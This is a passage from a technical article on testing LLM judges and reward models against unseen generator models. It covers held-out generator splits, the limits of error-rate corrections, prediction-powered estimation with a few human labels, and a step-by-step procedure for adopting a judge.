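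A better test splits the data by generator. Every response from a held-out generator goes into the test set, even when it is paired with a response from a training generator. The judge then can't succeed by having learned how often the held-out generator wins.

All models from one family should go in the same set, either training or test. Training a judge on Gemma 2 outputs and testing it on Gemma 3 outputs covers only the mildest kind of novelty. A model trained on another model's text should go in the same set as that model, since *Preference Leakage* found that judges can favour such models. Each family can be held out in turn, much as Pieper and Voran retrained their speech predictor with one dataset left out each time.

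Holding out a model family still leaves models of the same age from other companies in the training set, and these may resemble the held-out family in formatting, length and ability. Also splitting by release date removes them, because the judge trains only on generators released before a cutoff date and is tested only on later ones, as in real use. For a prompted judge, the cutoff is the date its own training ended.

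All the generators should answer the same questions, so that the effect of harder questions isn't mistaken for the judge's failure on new generators. The judge's training data should contain none of these questions, which rules out memorized answers.

To explain any drop in accuracy, evaluators need the same two controls as Singh and colleagues' experiment: the base model without judge training, and a judge retrained on the same amount of data from the new generators. They can then calculate the interaction measure described earlier, which separates the benefit of familiarity from the benefit of better training data.

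A test should report results for pairs from the same generator separately from results for pairs from different generators, because only the second kind can reveal a bias towards a whole system. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus random error, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.5 to everything a new system writes. When both responses come from that system, the bonus cancels and the judge is right 75% of the time, the same as for old systems. But the judge prefers the new system to an old system of equal quality in 60% of comparisons.

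Accuracy alone would hardly reveal this, since it falls only from 75% to 74% on the mixed pairs. The drop is small because the bonus corrects almost as many verdicts as it makes wrong. A useful report therefore also gives the difference between the win rate the judge gives each new generator and that generator's true win rate.

### Why the number of generators limits precision

Suppose a test has G held-out generators and n pairs from each. The variance of the judge's average accuracy is roughly

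s_b²/G + s_w²/(Gn)

Here s_b is the standard deviation of the judge's true accuracy across generators, and s_w is the standard deviation of a single verdict, scored as right or wrong. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, s_w is about 43 points. The table assumes s_b is 5 points.

| Generators (G) | Pairs from each (n) | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
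| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 1.2 points |

With five generators, the standard error can't fall below 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, no matter how many pairs come from each. Spreading the same 2,000 labels over 20 generators is more precise than collecting 50,000 labels from five. Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiment estimated a penalty of only about 2.6 points for unfamiliar generators, which a test with five generators could easily miss.

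Comparing two judges on the same generators can be more precise, because differences in difficulty that affect both judges cancel. But related generators add less information than the formula assumes, so five models from one family are closer to one observation than to five. The formula also assumes that the generators are a random sample of the systems the judge will evaluate, but next year's models may not resemble them.

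Even a precise estimate of a judge's average accuracy across systems is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them. If accuracy varies between systems with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be more than 5 points above or below the average on about a third of new systems. Measuring the judge's accuracy on a particular system requires labeling some of that system's outputs.

### Looking for disagreement between judges

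In a random sample, many labels go to pairs on which every judge agrees. An alternative is to look for the pairs on which judges disagree most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They took prompts from six benchmarks and rewrote them into more complex versions, in case the reward models had seen the originals. For each of 1,000 prompts, they then collected five responses from a pool of 20 language models.

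They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, the disagreement about two responses is

|[s_A(1) − s_A(2)] − [s_B(1) − s_B(2)]|

where s_A(1) is A's score for response 1. If A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. Luo and colleagues kept the ten most disputed pairs for each of the 45 combinations of reward models. That made 450 cases, where labelling every pair would have meant 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 served as the "oracle" that decided which response was better.

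Agreement with the oracle ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does much better on RewardBench 2. The ranking stayed nearly the same across five runs with different prompts and language models. Rankings based on the same number of randomly chosen pairs varied much more.

These percentages cover only pairs on which two reward models choose different responses, so they are not overall accuracies. The oracle can agree with only one of the two, so the average over all ten reward models has to be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%. A reward model with 24.9% may still be right about most ordinary pairs. The selection may also favour reward models whose rescaled scores are widely spread. Their largest score differences dominate the formula, so the selected pairs will tend to be ones where they score the two responses far apart and the other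 model scores them almost equally.

Using a language model as the oracle is another weakness. Claude agreed with the majority view of three researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 disputed pairs, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle may have stylistic preferences of its own. One of their examples shows how hard these are to rule out. Two responses to a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff both debunk the myth of mass suicide, and Claude preferred the one that opens by calling the question fantastic. Luo and colleagues treat the choice of the other response as a sign of bias towards short answers, although a reader might reasonably prefer it.

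Luo and colleagues don't report results for individual generators, so their study doesn't show how judges handle an unseen one. An evaluator could adapt the method by filling the pool with a new system's outputs and having people label the pairs on which the judges disagree. This would find examples of failure with little human labeling, but it would miss any error that all the judges share. The disputed pairs are also unrepresentative, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate the judge's overall accuracy or the system's true win rate.

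The disputed pairs can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of them raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score fell in two of the six categories.

### How a correction can fail

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, two rates describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a system is right on a share θ of questions, the judge will report a share

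p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It is attractive because an evaluator can measure the judge's two rates once, on labelled outputs from an old system, and reuse them for every later system.

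According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the correction stays unbiased even if the new system is right more or less often than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying the share of right answers in the labelled set. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while another method, which converts judge scores into expected quality, was off by as much as 14 points. Without such a shift, the other method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points against the correction's 3.2. But this test varied only the share of right answers, and a new system can also change the judge's error rates.

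Here is an invented example in which the judge becomes less willing to accept right answers:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy the judge reports | 76% | 71% |
| Corrected with the old system's rates | 80% | 73% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 80% | 85% |

The new system is 5 points better, but the judge's raw verdicts make it look 5 points worse. Correcting with the old rates makes it look 7 points worse, because the correction divides the reported gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 for the old system. The division is meant to restore a true gap that the judge's errors have shrunk, but here the reported gap is in the wrong direction, so the division increases the error.

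Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error in the new system's corrected score:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

J (Youden's J) is the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, measured on the old system's outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the example, the error is 0.85 × (−0.1) / 0.7, or about −12 percentage points. The same change in sensitivity would cause a larger error with a weaker judge, because J would be smaller.

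Fiedler found a real case that was worse than the invented one. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Qwen served as the old system, with labels from the answer key, and Gemma served as the new one.

| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Gap (95% interval) |
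|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting with Qwen's rates turned Gemma's lead of about 5 points into a deficit of 33, and the true value was well outside the interval. Correcting with Gemma's own rates removed the false certainty, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

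A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted a smaller share of Gemma 3's correct answers (74.6%) than of Qwen's (97.5%), even though it belongs to the same model family as Gemma 3. Something in Gemma 3's responses, such as reasoning too brief to assess, may have lowered both judges' acceptance rates.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the two values are close. A large difference is a clear warning, as it was in biology, but a small one is not enough to justify using error rates from one system to correct another's score. On mathematics questions, where Qwen and Gemma were almost equally accurate, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero. But correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

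J can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. Suppose the judge in the invented example is stricter with the new system, so that sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and specificity rises from 0.8 to 0.9. J is 0.7 for both systems, but the correction underestimates the new system by 14 points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Combining many judge scores with a few new labels

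*Prediction-powered estimation* avoids borrowed error rates by using labels from the new system itself. People label a small random sample of its outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set without labels. The estimate is

ȳ + λ(f̄_large − f̄_sample)

Here ȳ is the average human label in the sample, and the two f̄ terms are the judge's average scores for the larger set and for the sample. The human labels set the level of the estimate. The judge's scores only help to show whether the sample was unusually good or bad by chance, and λ controls how much weight that evidence gets.

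In the invented example, people label 200 of the new system's answers and find 83% of them right. The judge accepted 68% of those 200 answers and 71% of several thousand others, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. With the best weight for this judge, λ = 0.37, the estimate becomes 83 + 0.37 × (71 − 68), or about 84%. The judge's low sensitivity for this system doesn't bias the result, because it affects the sample and the larger set equally.

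The 200 labels alone give a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding the judge with a weight of λ = 0.37 reduces it to 2.2, but with λ = 1 the judge's errors would raise it to 3.0.

When the larger set is very large, the best weight reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, which is 22% in this example. Dorner and colleagues' limit on such savings also applies here.

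Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the savings for translation on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. To compare systems, they used the difference between two systems' scores on the same passage. The last column of the table, calculated from the published variances, shows a different saving, which comes from having people rate both systems on the same passages instead of separate ones.

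| Dataset | Labels saved by the best metric | Labels saved by BLEU | Labels saved by using the same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

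The best metric saved only 9% to 19% of the human labels. In five of the six datasets, rating both systems on the same passages saved more than any metric did. A metric can rank systems well and still save few labels, because savings depend on how well it tracks differences on individual passages. On English–Chinese, CometKiwi's average scores for the 15 systems had a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, but it saved less than a fifth of the labels.

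An older metric could still be nearly as useful as a new one. On the 2024 translations, COMET-22 reduced the number of labels needed by 11.2%, compared with 12.4% for MetricX-24 and 6.9% for the prompted judge GEMBA-ESA. Prompted judges have improved since then and may now reduce it further.

The stronger reason to collect human labels is that confidence intervals based on a judge's scores alone can be badly wrong. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

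With very small samples, the usual significance test can report too many false differences, because the evaluator has to estimate λ and the variances from the same few labels. In simulations with 20 labels and two equally good systems, the test found a difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the score differences, stayed close to 5% but was less likely to detect real differences.

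Prediction-powered estimates also depend on the labelled sample being typical. In Fiedler's biology test, they put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which is the right order but about three times the true gap. The judge was so weak on Gemma's answers that Gemma's estimate depended almost entirely on the labelled questions, which seem to have favoured Gemma more than the remaining questions did. When the judge adds little information, no estimator can correct for an atypical sample like this.

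### A procedure for adopting a judge on a new model

1. Decide how small a difference between systems would matter, and budget labels for it. If exactly one of two systems is right on 20% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap takes about 620 questions with labels for both systems. A judge that saves 15% reduces this to about 530.

2. Choose a judge unrelated to either system. Ask whether the new model's developers used it, or a similar judge, for training or for selecting outputs. If they did, use another judge. A panel of several model families dilutes individual biases but not shared ones.

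3. Run the judge on the new model and on a familiar one, using the same questions. Keep the judge's version and prompt fixed throughout.

4. Draw a random sample of the questions and have people label both models' answers, without showing them the models' names or the judge's verdicts.

5. Compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the two models. Expect a rough figure for specificity if the new model is strong. When a model is right 85% of the time, 200 labels include only about 30 wrong answers, and a specificity of 0.8 then has a standard error of about 7 points.

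6. Report the prediction-powered estimate and its interval next to the estimate from human labels alone. If the judge barely narrows the interval, leave it out.

7. Spend any remaining labels on pairs that divide several judges, to learn what kinds of mistakes they make. Keep these labels out of the estimates in step 6.

8. Repeat the check for each major release of the model and each change to the judge. If the new labels go into retraining the judge, test the retrained version on a generator that supplied none of them.
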